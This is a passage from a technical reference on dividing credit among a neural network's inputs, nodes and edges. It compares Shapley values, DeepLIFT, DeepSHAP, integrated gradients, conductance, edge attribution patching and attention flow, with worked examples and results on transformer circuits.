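In the flat example the multiplier is $1/2$, and the input gets the full unit. Shrikumar and colleagues call the last step the chain rule for multipliers because it has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives. But they adopted it as a definition because it makes the credits sum to the total, so a Shapley value calculated for the whole network would not necessarily obey it.

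### Why the Shapley value has no chain rule

A small example shows that it doesn't. The example is this reference's own and does not come from the papers on these methods. Let

$$Y = \max(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1,\ 0),$$

and let both inputs go from 0 to 1. The sum inside goes from $-1$ to $2$, a change of 3, to which $x_1$ contributes 1 and $x_2$ contributes 2. The output goes from 0 to 2, so the multiplier of the threshold is $2/3$. The rescale rule therefore gives $x_1$ a credit of $2/3$ and $x_2$ a credit of $4/3$.

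For the Shapley value of the whole function, $x_1$ alone earns 0, $x_2$ alone earns 1, and both together earn 2. The credits are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0 + 1) = \tfrac12, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 + 2) = \tfrac32.$$

Each local step was exact. The credits of 1 and 2 are the Shapley values of the sum, and a function with one input must give that input all the credit. The error comes from combining the steps, because the Shapley values require a different slope for each player and a backward pass stores only one. The stored multiplier, $2/3$, is the average slope of the threshold between $-1$ and $2$, but no single player moves the sum that far. When $x_1$ joins first, it moves the sum from $-1$ to $0$, where the threshold is flat. When it joins second, it moves the sum from $1$ to $2$, where the slope is 1. Its average slope is $1/2$. For $x_2$ the slopes are $1/2$ and $1$, which average $3/4$.

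When each input is 0 or 1, the same function can be written as $x_2 + x_1x_2$. The rescale rule doesn't cover products, but a product of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1 is an AND, and Shapley values give each input $1/2$. Adding the credit from the separate $x_2$ term gives $1/2$ for $x_1$ and $3/2$ for $x_2$.

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, then threshold, with the rescale rule | 2/3 | 4/3 |
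| $x_2 + x_1x_2$, node by node | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley value of the whole function | 1/2 | 3/2 |

We can get the same disagreement in credits without changing the formula, so it doesn't depend on the two formulas differing for fractional inputs. If we draw the sum and the threshold as one node and give that node its exact Shapley values, the credits change from $2/3$ and $4/3$ to $1/2$ and $3/2$.

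### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the two networks agree on all real inputs. Written with $\max$, the networks are

$$f = \max\big(\max(x_1, 0) - 1 - \max(x_2, 0),\ 0\big),$$
$$g = \max\big(\max(x_1 - 1, 0) - \max(x_2, 0),\ 0\big).$$

They differ only in where they subtract 1. When $x_1 \ge 1$ the formulas are the same, and when $x_1 < 1$ both outputs are 0. Let $x_1$ go from 0 to 3 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1, so that the output goes from 0 to 1.

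In $f$, the input to the outer threshold goes from $-1$ to $1$. The threshold's multiplier is $1/2$, so the rescale rule gives $x_1$ a credit of $3/2$ and $x_2$ $-1/2$. In $g$, the inner threshold turns the change of 3 in $x_1$ into a change of 2, and the outer threshold has a multiplier of 1, so the credits are $2$ and $-1$. DeepLIFT therefore lacks implementation invariance. The Shapley value gives $3/2$ and $-1/2$ for both networks because it depends only on the function.

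According to Sundararajan and colleagues, relevance propagation fails on this example too. Whether it does depends on how the rule treats constants such as the $-1$. If we leave them out of the denominators, the credits are the same as DeepLIFT's. If we include them, we get gradient times input, which gives the inputs $3$ and $-1$ in both networks and the constant another $-1$. The inputs' credits then don't depend on the implementation, but they sum to 2 instead of 1.

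Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a chain rule for discrete gradients, but the inequality they give doesn't explain it. It compares one ratio of changes with a product of two ratios whose middle terms cancel, so the two sides are equal whenever no denominator is zero. The failure doesn't arise in a chain of nodes with one input each. It arises when a node has several inputs, because the change they produce together must then be divided among them.

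### Splitting the inputs more finely

The rescale rule can give no credit to an input that matters. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network that computes $\min(i_1, i_2)$ as $i_1 - \max(i_1 - i_2, 0)$, with a reference value of 0 for both inputs. The rule gives all the credit to the smaller input.

Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive and negative contributions to a threshold into two groups and treats each group as a player. Each group gets its Shapley value, which its members share in proportion to their contributions. This splits the minimum equally. The rule also gives $3/2$ and $-1/2$ on both $f$ and $g$, because each threshold has at most one positive and one negative input, so the groups are the individual players. In $\max(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1, 0)$ both contributions are positive, so they are in the same group and the credits stay at $2/3$ and $4/3$.

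A test on simulated DNA shows that the difference can matter in a trained network. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted two short patterns into random sequences of 200 letters, so that a quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter contained neither, and the rest contained only one. One of the network's tasks was to detect when both were present, which is an AND. On this task, the rescale rule and gradient times input sometimes gave one of the patterns no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. But Shrikumar and colleagues also found cases where the rescale rule was preferable, because RevealCancel can give credit to noise that never reaches a threshold.

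Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, treat both rules as cases of one method. The method divides a node's inputs into $K$ groups, calculates the groups' exact Shapley values and splits each value linearly within its group. The rescale rule is the case $K = 1$, and RevealCancel is a case of $K = 2$. With one input per group, the node's credits are exact, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with $K$. Even then, the credits may not be exact when several nodes are composed, as the example with a separate sum and threshold showed.

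### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP applies the same idea to whole models. Suppose the output of one model is the input of the next, as when a neural network extracts features for a set of decision trees. Let $\psi^{i+1}_b$ be the credit that has reached output $b$ of model $i$, and let $\hat\phi_{ab}$ be the credit that model $i$ alone gives its input $a$ for the change $\Delta_b$ in that output. The generalised rescale rule of Chen and colleagues is

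$$\psi^i_a = \sum_b \hat\phi_{ab}\,\frac{\psi^{i+1}_b}{\Delta_b}.$$

The credits $\hat\phi_{ab}$ can come from a different method for each model, such as an exact Shapley algorithm for trees and DeepLIFT for neural networks. They need only sum to $\Delta_b$. Summing the formula over $a$ cancels the denominator, so each layer's credits have the same total as the next layer's, and Chen and colleagues prove that this total is the whole change in the output. The resulting credits are exact Shapley values if every model in the series is linear, and biased estimates otherwise.

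If $\Delta_b = 0$, the rule passes no credit back through $b$. In the two-rocks example, the node for Billy's hit is 0 in both runs, so in the detailed model Billy gets no credit and Suzy gets all of it. In the simple model, where the output is an OR of the two throws, they get $1/2$ each. Credit in the AND version of the two-route graph also depends on how the network computes the function. If it uses $\max(X_1 + X_2 - 1, 0)$, each route gets $1/2$. If it uses $X_1 - \max(X_1 - X_2, 0)$, the inner node doesn't change between runs and the direct route gets all the credit.

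The original DeepSHAP of 2017 used the average input as its single background. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, a shorter version of the 2022 paper, show that credits should be calculated separately for many backgrounds and then averaged. When they explained an image classifier using an all-black background, dark pixels got almost no credit, because a pixel that equals its background value has no change to explain. Averaging the credits over 1,000 random background images removed this bias.

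The 2022 paper makes a good practical case for the local approach. In a simulated loan decision, one firm's model computed a credit score, another firm's model computed a fraud score, and a bank's model combined the two with its own data. A flat Shapley calculation would need access to all three models. With the rescale rule, the bank can explain its own model and send each firm the credit assigned to its score. Each firm then distributes that credit among its own inputs without revealing its model. In tests that removed the highest-ranked features, this method did about as well as the best general-purpose methods, and it was several orders of magnitude faster.

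*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes an approximation that passes probability distributions through the network and has a lower bias than DeepLIFT. Another approach restricts the network's architecture so that each hidden node has few inputs, which makes its exact Shapley values practical to compute.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Derivatives do have a chain rule, so one can keep it by replacing finite changes with very small ones. Sundararajan and colleagues move the input along a straight line from background to foreground and add up the gradients on the way:

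$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

These integrated gradients sum to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. They depend only on the function, so they satisfy implementation invariance. Usually, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate them.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend the method to hidden units. The conductance of a unit is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. If $x_j(\alpha)$ is the value of node $j$ at point $\alpha$ on the line, its conductance is

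$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{dx_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The definition extends directly to edges. With $f_k$ as the function that computes node $k$ from its parents, the credit of the edge from $j$ to $k$ is

$$\phi_{jk} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{dx_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

Summing over the parents of $k$ turns the last two factors into $dx_k/d\alpha$, and summing over the children of $j$ turns the first two into $\partial Y/\partial x_j$. Each sum gives the conductance of the node in question, so inflow equals outflow at every intermediate node. Redrawing two nodes as one doesn't change the credits of the remaining edges, because the chain rule gives the same derivative either way.

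The rescale rule goes wrong in network $g$ because it uses only the starting and ending values of the two hidden units. As the input moves along its line, $\max(x_1 - 1, 0)$ stays at 0 for the first third of the way while $\max(x_2, 0)$ is already rising, and the output starts to rise only at the halfway point. Integrating the gradients over the second half gives credits of $3/2$ and $-1/2$. The rescale rule gives $2$ and $-1$, which would be the credits if the hidden values moved in a straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ and the output rose from the beginning. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, prove that conductance is the same as integrating gradients along the path the hidden layer takes. They still found that DeepLIFT gave strong results and was faster.

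On the graph where Shapley Flow and the recursive value disagreed, with $Y = X_4^2 \cdot X_3$, conductance gives $X_3 \to X_4$ a credit of $16/3$ and $X_3 \to Y$ a credit of $8/3$, compared with 5 and 3 under Shapley Flow and 4 and 4 under the recursive value. If we divide the input into $n$ equal sources, Shapley Flow gives $X_3 \to X_4$ a credit of $16/3 - 4/(3n^2)$, which approaches the conductance as $n$ grows. Economists know integrated gradients as the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs.

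This requires the network to be differentiable almost everywhere, and it makes the credits depend on the network's behaviour between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues cite such implicit assumptions as a reason not to use conductance or DeepLIFT on causal graphs with discrete variables. For example, $X_1X_2$ and $X_1^2X_2$ both compute AND on inputs of 0 and 1. In the two-route graph, the first gives each route $1/2$, while the second gives the direct route $2/3$. The formulas for our first example also get different credits, with $2/3$ and $4/3$ for the threshold and $1/2$ and $3/2$ for $x_2 + x_1x_2$.

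Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether conductance predicts the effect of removing filters (groups of units that detect the same feature) from an image classifier. On 100 images, they removed high-conductance filters one at a time. The drop in the class score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They consider the higher correlation an artefact, because removing a single filter is itself much like taking a discrete gradient. But an analyst who wants to predict single removals still has a reason to use gradient times activation, the simpler score. Conductance did well at finding sets of filters that mattered together, and removing 3.7 filters on average was enough to change the prediction.

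### The choice of path

Any path from background to foreground gives credits that sum to the total, and nothing so far requires the line to be straight. Relying on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing, Sundararajan and colleagues say that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy efficiency, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. This can be true only if averages over several paths count as path methods, since averaging preserves all four properties. The flat Shapley value is such an average, in which each order of arrival is a path that changes one input at a time. The result about path methods is therefore close to Weber's theorem, in which dropping symmetry left all the random-order values.

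Sundararajan and colleagues also use symmetry to single out the straight-line path. They require two interchangeable inputs with the same background and foreground values to get equal credit. If one input runs ahead of the other on the path, the one that lags behind gets more credit for a function that grows with their product. They conclude that integrated gradients are the only path method with this property, unless we average over paths. On $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1$ going from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

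Both uniqueness claims needed correction.

- *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that the straight line is not the only symmetric choice. The condition restricts the path only when two inputs share both their background and their foreground values. A rule can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. The counterexample is artificial, as the paper admits, and is no argument for using curves.
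- Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that the theorems from economics cover a different class of functions from the ones that neural networks compute. They recover the uniqueness results by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if moving towards the foreground never lowers the output, no credit may be negative. Weber's theorem needed much the same condition.

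Despite the first correction, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a curved path, still cites the original theorem as valid for symmetry on all functions.

### Should the implementation matter?

Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance on the grounds that attribution means dividing the output among the inputs, a definition that doesn't mention the network's internals. They add that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can end at different parameter settings that compute the same function, and the credits shouldn't depend on which one training reaches. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that without the axiom, credits may carry information about the architecture. Chen and colleagues accept the criticism of their own method, DeepSHAP. They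 recommend it for debugging and generating hypotheses, and suggest slower axiomatic methods or interpretable models where the stakes are high.

Someone who studies circuits is looking for information about the architecture. A linear example shows why this matters, though the argument is not taken from any of these papers. Let $u = x_1 + x_2$, $v = x_2$ and $Y = u - v$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. The function equals $x_1$, so a simpler network could pass $x_1$ straight to the output. In the original network, $u$ gets a credit of 2 and $v$ gets $-1$, and holding $v$ at its background value raises the output from 1 to 2. We could not learn any of this from a rule that had to ignore the implementation.

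The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because implementation invariance applies only to the inputs' credit. In the last example, $x_2$ gets $+1$ through $u$ and $-1$ through $v$, so its total credit is zero, as in the simpler network. Conductance keeps the inputs' credit invariant while assigning internal credit according to the mechanism, and Shapley Flow does the same when the inputs are the original sources.

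The difference between $2$ and $3/2$ comes from where each network subtracts 1. In $g$, the threshold of 1 applies to $x_1$ before it is combined with $x_2$, so only the credit of $x_1$ is reduced. In $f$, the threshold comes later and scales down both contributions. A defender of DeepLIFT could go further and say that the credits of the inputs should reflect this difference in mechanism too. But the credits for $\max(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1, 0)$ also changed when we drew its sum and threshold as a single node, even though the network performed the same steps in both drawings. An analyst who uses the rescale rule therefore can't tell from the credits alone whether two networks work differently or are only drawn differently.

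## Credit in transformer circuits: patching scores and attribution graphs

Circuit researchers usually measure credit experimentally, through activation patching. They run a model on two prompts, copy a component's value from one run into the other, and record how the output changes. Each patch corresponds to one marginal contribution in a cooperative game, although the method did not come from game theory. This correspondence makes it easier to see what the patch leaves out.

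### The model as a graph

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat a transformer as a set of components that read from and write to a residual stream, a running total at each token position. Every attention head and every MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons) adds its output to this total. A component's input is therefore the sum of the outputs of everything before it, and each term in the sum can serve as an edge.

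*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses this graph, with one node for each head, each MLP layer, the input and the output. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the graph has 158 nodes. Each component feeds every component in later layers, and the heads also feed the MLP in their own layer. The graph has 32,491 edges if we count a head's three inputs (query, key and value) separately.

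To patch a single edge, the researcher replaces one term in one component's input and leaves the others unchanged. This follows the message rule of Singal and Michailidis, in which an inactive edge passes on its parent's background value.

### Patching in and patching out

Circuit researchers call the background run "corrupted" and the foreground run "clean". Let $v(S)$ be the change in output when the components in $S$ have their clean values and the rest have their corrupted ones. Patching component $i$ into the corrupted run measures

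$$v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset),$$

its marginal contribution to the empty coalition. Patching it out of the clean run, by giving it back its corrupted value, measures

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

its marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others. If we take the two routes into $Y$ in the two-route graph as the components, each route gets the following results.

| Version | Patched into the corrupted run | Patched out of the clean run | Shapley value |
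|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

With two players, the Shapley value is the average of the two experiments. With $n$ players, each experiment has a weight of only $1/n$. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) shows this for patching out, which it calls leave-one-out. For 144 heads, the two experiments have a combined weight of $1/72$.

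As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, patching out alone will miss two representations that can each do the same job. Patching in finds these but misses components that need a partner. Comparing the two scores therefore separates AND from OR, a difference that the Shapley value averages away.

For components in series, however, the two experiments don't belong to the same game. If head A acts only through head B, patching B into the corrupted run changes the answer, which requires $v(\{B\}) = 1$. Patching A out of the clean run makes B recompute and restores the corrupted run's answer, which requires $v(\{B\}) = 0$. Patching in follows the causal game, where absent nodes recompute their values, while patching out follows the message rule. Both experiments give each head a score of 1, so averaging them credits the pair with two units for one unit of output.

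### Edge attribution patching

Patching tens of thousands of edges one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. Let $\Delta z_u$ be the change in component $u$'s output from the corrupted to the clean run. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\Delta z_u \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial (\text{input of } v)},$$

which takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. A gradient from the corrupted run estimates the effect of patching in, and one from the clean run estimates the effect of patching out.

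If the network computes the AND of two routes as $r_1r_2$ and the OR as $r_1 + r_2 - r_1r_2$, the gradient estimates are exact. For the AND, the gradient with respect to either route is 0 at the corrupted run and 1 at the clean run, and for the OR it is the reverse. But a network could compute the AND as $r_1^2r_2$. The gradient score for $r_1$ at the clean run is then 2, although patching $r_1$ out lowers the output by only 1.

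EAP-IG applies the idea of integrated gradients and averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two runs:

$$\Delta z_u \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}\bigg|_{\text{point } k}.$$

Park and colleagues describe a path between the corrupted and clean activations. A common variant, EAP-IG-inputs, interpolates only the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and computes all other activations from them. In the limit of many interpolation points, it gives each route $1/2$ for both AND ($r_1r_2$) and OR ($r_1 + r_2 - r_1r_2$), so, like the Shapley value, it doesn't distinguish between them.

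The table checks both methods against the analyst's list, using EAP-IG-inputs with many points.

| Property | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | only on the cut next to the input |
| Symmetry | only if the function treats both components alike | same |
| Dummy | only if the function ignores the component | same |
| Linearity | yes, in the chosen output score | same |
| Flow conservation | guaranteed only at linear nodes | same |
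| Boundary consistency | yes | yes |
| Prediction of removals | guaranteed only for linear effects | same |
| Dependence on the actual internals | yes | yes |

Efficiency fails for EAP in the AND example, where the scores sum to 0 or 2. Flow conservation fails because the method treats each node as linear. The scores on the edges into a node $v$ sum to the change in its input times the gradient there, and the scores on the edges out of $v$ sum to the change in its output times the gradient there. The chain rule relates the two gradients by the node's slope at one point, but the node's average slope between the runs relates the two changes. These slopes are equal if the node is linear, but they can differ if it is nonlinear, as an MLP is.

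Averaging the gradient doesn't repair this. Take the chain $X_2 = X_1^2$, $Y = X_2^2$, with $X_1$ going from 0 to 1. EAP-IG-inputs gives the first edge a score of 1 and the second

$$1 \cdot \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac23.$$

Conductance gives 1 on both edges because it multiplies each gradient by the rate at which $X_2$ is changing at that point. EAP-IG-inputs instead multiplies every gradient by the total change in $X_2$. The embeddings change at a constant rate, so the scores on edges out of the input are integrated gradients and sum to the whole change in the output.

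The method satisfies boundary consistency almost trivially, because an edge's score doesn't depend on the choice of boundary. Given boundary consistency, efficiency on every cut would imply flow conservation, as it does for Shapley Flow. So if conservation fails anywhere, the edge scores on at least one cut must add up to the wrong total.

Symmetry and the dummy axiom can fail because gradients depend on the function's values between the two runs. In $r_1^2r_2$, the routes are interchangeable when each is either 0 or 1, but EAP-IG-inputs gives them $2/3$ and $1/3$. The function $r_1r_2(1 - r_2)$ is 0 for all four combinations of 0 and 1, so both routes are dummies, yet they get $1/6$ and $-1/6$.

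Linearity depends on the choice of output score. Park and colleagues measure how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the clean run, typically with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Edge scores are linear in this divergence but not in the logits, the raw scores for possible next tokens. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero. EAP with a clean-run gradient would therefore score every edge zero, and averaging gradients over the path avoids this.

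### Tests of faithfulness

These methods are usually judged by whether they find a faithful circuit, not by axioms. To test faithfulness, researchers keep the edges with the highest scores, ablate the rest, and measure how much of the model's performance on a task remains.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) compares EAP and EAP-IG-inputs with its own method on four models. The tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), subject–verb agreement (SVA) and multiple-choice questions (MCQA). An IOI prompt introduces two people, repeats one name as the giver of an object and stops before the recipient, and the model must supply the other name. The table gives the area between each method's faithfulness curve and optimal performance, so lower is better.

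| Model | IOI: EAP | IOI: EAP-IG | SVA: EAP | SVA: EAP-IG | MCQA: EAP | MCQA: EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In the table, EAP-IG is never worse than EAP, and it does much better in two cases, Qwen2.5-0.5B on IOI and Llama 3.2-1B on MCQA. The gradient-free method from Saurez and colleagues never beats EAP-IG. The table has no error bars, so differences of 0.01 mean little.

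These results support the edge ranking more than the credits themselves. Doubling every score would violate efficiency without changing the circuit. In the OR graph, a circuit with only one of the two routes is perfectly faithful, even though the other route could do the same job.

Ablating heads directly gives mixed results. Park and colleagues used EAP-IG to find heads that belonged to a model's circuits after training on reasoning but not before, then zeroed roughly 5 to 10 of them. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of about one of the contest's 30 problems. In the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, and it also rose on two of the other three benchmarks. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the new heads confuse the model. The results also show that a head can belong to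 a circuit even when removing it doesn't reduce accuracy.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues report a stronger correlation between scores and the effects of removal, using a method without patching or gradients. They score how strongly a component affects later attention scores or MLP neurons, then subtract its output from what the later attention or MLP layers read and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Within each layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the damage from removing it was between 0.72 and 0.96 for models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These scores measure the strength of interactions, not shares of a total, so the result doesn't validate any rule for dividing credit.

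### Attribution graphs

Most of the properties in the table hold without further conditions if the network is linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds a replacement model that is easier to analyse, then holds parts of it fixed for each prompt to get a linear graph.

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers. It consists of features, units of which only a few are active at a time, and each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.
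2. For a given prompt, they run the original model and freeze its attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position takes from every other. They also freeze the denominators that normalise the residual stream.
3. They add error nodes for the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstruction. With these, the replacement matches the original model's output on this prompt.
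4. They calculate the direct effects between the nodes, and remove those that hardly affect the output.

According to *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, the graph contains the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the output logits. Each active feature's input is a weighted sum of what comes before it, plus constants, so the theorem for linear graphs gives every edge's credit. The method divides the output itself, rather than a difference between two prompts as patching does, so every node's background value is zero.

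In this graph, the axioms no longer conflict. Shapley Flow, the recursive Shapley value and conductance all give the same edge credits, and patching in has the same effect as patching out. Credits sum to the total on every cut if we include the constants and error nodes. They also exactly predict the effect of removals, as long as the frozen parts stay frozen and the same features stay active.

This last condition is a serious one. When a head takes information from another position, it multiplies an attention weight $p$ by a value $w$. Write $p'$ and $w'$ for their corrupted values. The change in the product is

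$$pw - p'w' = p(w - w') + (p - p')w'.$$

Freezing the attention weight at $p$ keeps the first term and drops the second. If both $p$ and $w$ go from 0 to 1, the product is an AND, and the frozen graph gives all the credit to the value, even though returning $p$ to 0 in the real model would remove the whole output. Freezing removes the conflict between the axioms only because the attention weight can no longer receive credit.

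Researchers used path patching, which patches chosen edges, to find a circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Some heads in this circuit suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output, which changes where those heads attend. A graph with frozen attention patterns shows which information the copying heads moved, but it leaves out this influence on their queries.

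Contribution and causal effect can differ even when a method traces credit back through attention scores. Chen and colleagues hold the attention weights and MLP activations at their values for the prompt, but pass credit on to the components that produced them. The total credit is almost conserved. On IOI, components in the first layer got high credit on every prompt, including control prompts without the task. Components of the known circuit at layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often on control prompts than on IOI prompts. So the analyst needs a comparison prompt to tell a task-specific component from one that acts like a constant.

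The other gap comes from error nodes, which have no parents. Credit stops when it reaches them, so the graph doesn't show which earlier computation produced the error. How much they matter depends on the transcoder. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that the largest replacement model and the original agree on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts. Error nodes correct the mismatch on a particular prompt, but only by adding whatever the replacement model missed.

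Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, report that their method, which also uses transcoders, leaves 15–20% of the variance unexplained. The preprint gives few details, and the figure doesn't apply to the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues. Unexplained variance also differs from the share of credit that ends at error nodes, because a small total error can still matter a great deal if it lies in a direction that the output depends on.

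### Queries, keys and values

Instead of freezing the attention pattern, an analyst can make it part of a small game. A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys and applies them to values. Saurez and colleagues treat these three inputs as players. A coalition's payoff $S_C$ measures how well the head's output distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one when the inputs in $C$ come from the clean prompt and the others from the corrupted prompt. The query's credit is

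$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13(S_Q - S_\emptyset) + \tfrac16(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac16(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac13(S_{QKV} - S_{KV}),$$

and the formulas for the key and the value have the same form. With eight coalitions per head, the exact calculation is cheap. The three inputs enter the head in parallel, so the problem with components in series doesn't arise within this game.

Chen and colleagues avoid the calculation by giving each of the three branches a weight of $1/3$. This is the Shapley value if the head has an effect only when all three inputs are clean (a three-way AND game). If the two prompts have the same keys, the key is a dummy and its Shapley value is zero, but equal weighting still gives it $1/3$.

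On IOI, Saurez and colleagues find that queries dominate in the heads that copy a name, as the path-patching circuit suggests, and that keys dominate in the heads that suppress the repeated name. According to path patching, however, earlier heads send information about the repeated name to the suppressing heads through the latter's values. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the methods use different payoffs, but they are a reason not to treat the split between queries, keys and values as a fixed property of a head.

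To get edge credits, Saurez and colleagues divide each input's share among the earlier components in proportion to what they supply along the relevant direction. These proportions sum to 1 for each input, so if a head's three shares also sum to 1, its incoming credit equals its outgoing credit. But as printed, their algorithm multiplies by the head's total importance twice, which would break this equality. Even a correct version would combine exact local Shapley values by a backward pass, which doesn't generally give the Shapley values of the whole network, as DeepSHAP showed.

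### Attention flow and the choice of game

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make a stronger claim for attention flow, a way of scoring tokens that Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020. It treats the token positions in each layer as nodes and the attention weights as the capacities of pipes between them, then finds the largest flow the pipes can carry from one end of the network to the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the flow through each node is its Shapley value if all the players are in the same layer.

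The proof depends on how they define the payoff. They calculate the maximum flow once, for the whole graph, and define $v(S)$ as the part that passes through the nodes in $S$. A node then adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is that amount. But any list of numbers can be the Shapley values of a game if we define $v(S)$ as the sum of the numbers in $S$. One of the payoffs that Eggen and colleagues build from attention weights is also a plain sum, so its Shapley values equal the original scores.

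Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also claim that leave-one-out values can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. Their own flow game is a counterexample, because removing a node in that game always lowers the payoff by exactly the node's Shapley value.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) object in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that nodes in one layer can have to share limited capacity later in the graph. Suppose a node can receive 0.5 from each of two tokens but can pass on only 0.5 in total. If we recalculate the maximum flow for each coalition, the flow is 0.5 for either token alone and for both together. This is an OR game worth 0.5, so the Shapley value gives each token 0.25. A single maximum-flow calculation for the whole graph may instead send all 0.5 through one token and nothing through the other.

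Metzger and colleagues instead calculate a separate maximum flow for each token and define a coalition's payoff as the sum. They call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial. In their example, each token gets 0.5, so the credits sum to 1 even though only 0.5 can flow through in total.

The ambiguity is common in practice. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) compared two ways of setting up the same maximum-flow problem and got different flows for every sentence they tried. They conclude that the 2021 scores are not well defined. To fix this, they add a penalty that grows as any flow approaches zero or its capacity, which leaves exactly one best flow. In the example with two tokens, this method splits the flow equally.

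This resolves the ambiguity but not the choice of game, because the payoff is still a sum of flows from a single calculation. If the second token can send only 0.25, the Shapley values with recalculated flows are 0.375 for the first token and 0.125 for the second. Even a very weak penalty gives the second token more than 0.15.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested three kinds of capacity on five text-classification datasets: attention weights, their gradients, and the product of the two. They masked the tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On IMDB film reviews, the average fall was 0.498 with the product and 0.313 with attention weights alone, compared with 0.350 for integrated gradients. Attention weights did worse than both the product and integrated gradients on all five datasets. Since all three kinds of capacity are equally guaranteed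 to give Shapley values, the product's improvement over attention weights must come from the gradients.

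## Impossibility theorems for credit assignment

Every scheme so far lacks some property on the circuit analyst's list. Some of these properties contradict each other, so no scheme can have them all. Two proofs of such contradictions need only the small graphs from the first section. Both proofs are original to this reference.

### A fixed total and one more copy

The first proof concerns symmetry, insertion invariance and efficiency over all nodes. Suppose a rule has all three, and apply it to the chain of copies with a payoff that treats the nodes alike. Two such payoffs are the causal game and the game in which each node recomputes its value from what it receives.

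1. With $k$ nodes, symmetry makes the credits equal and efficiency makes them sum to 1, so each node gets $1/k$.
2. If we insert one more copying node, the same argument gives each of the $k+1$ nodes $1/(k+1)$.
3. Insertion invariance requires the old nodes to keep $1/k$, which is a contradiction.

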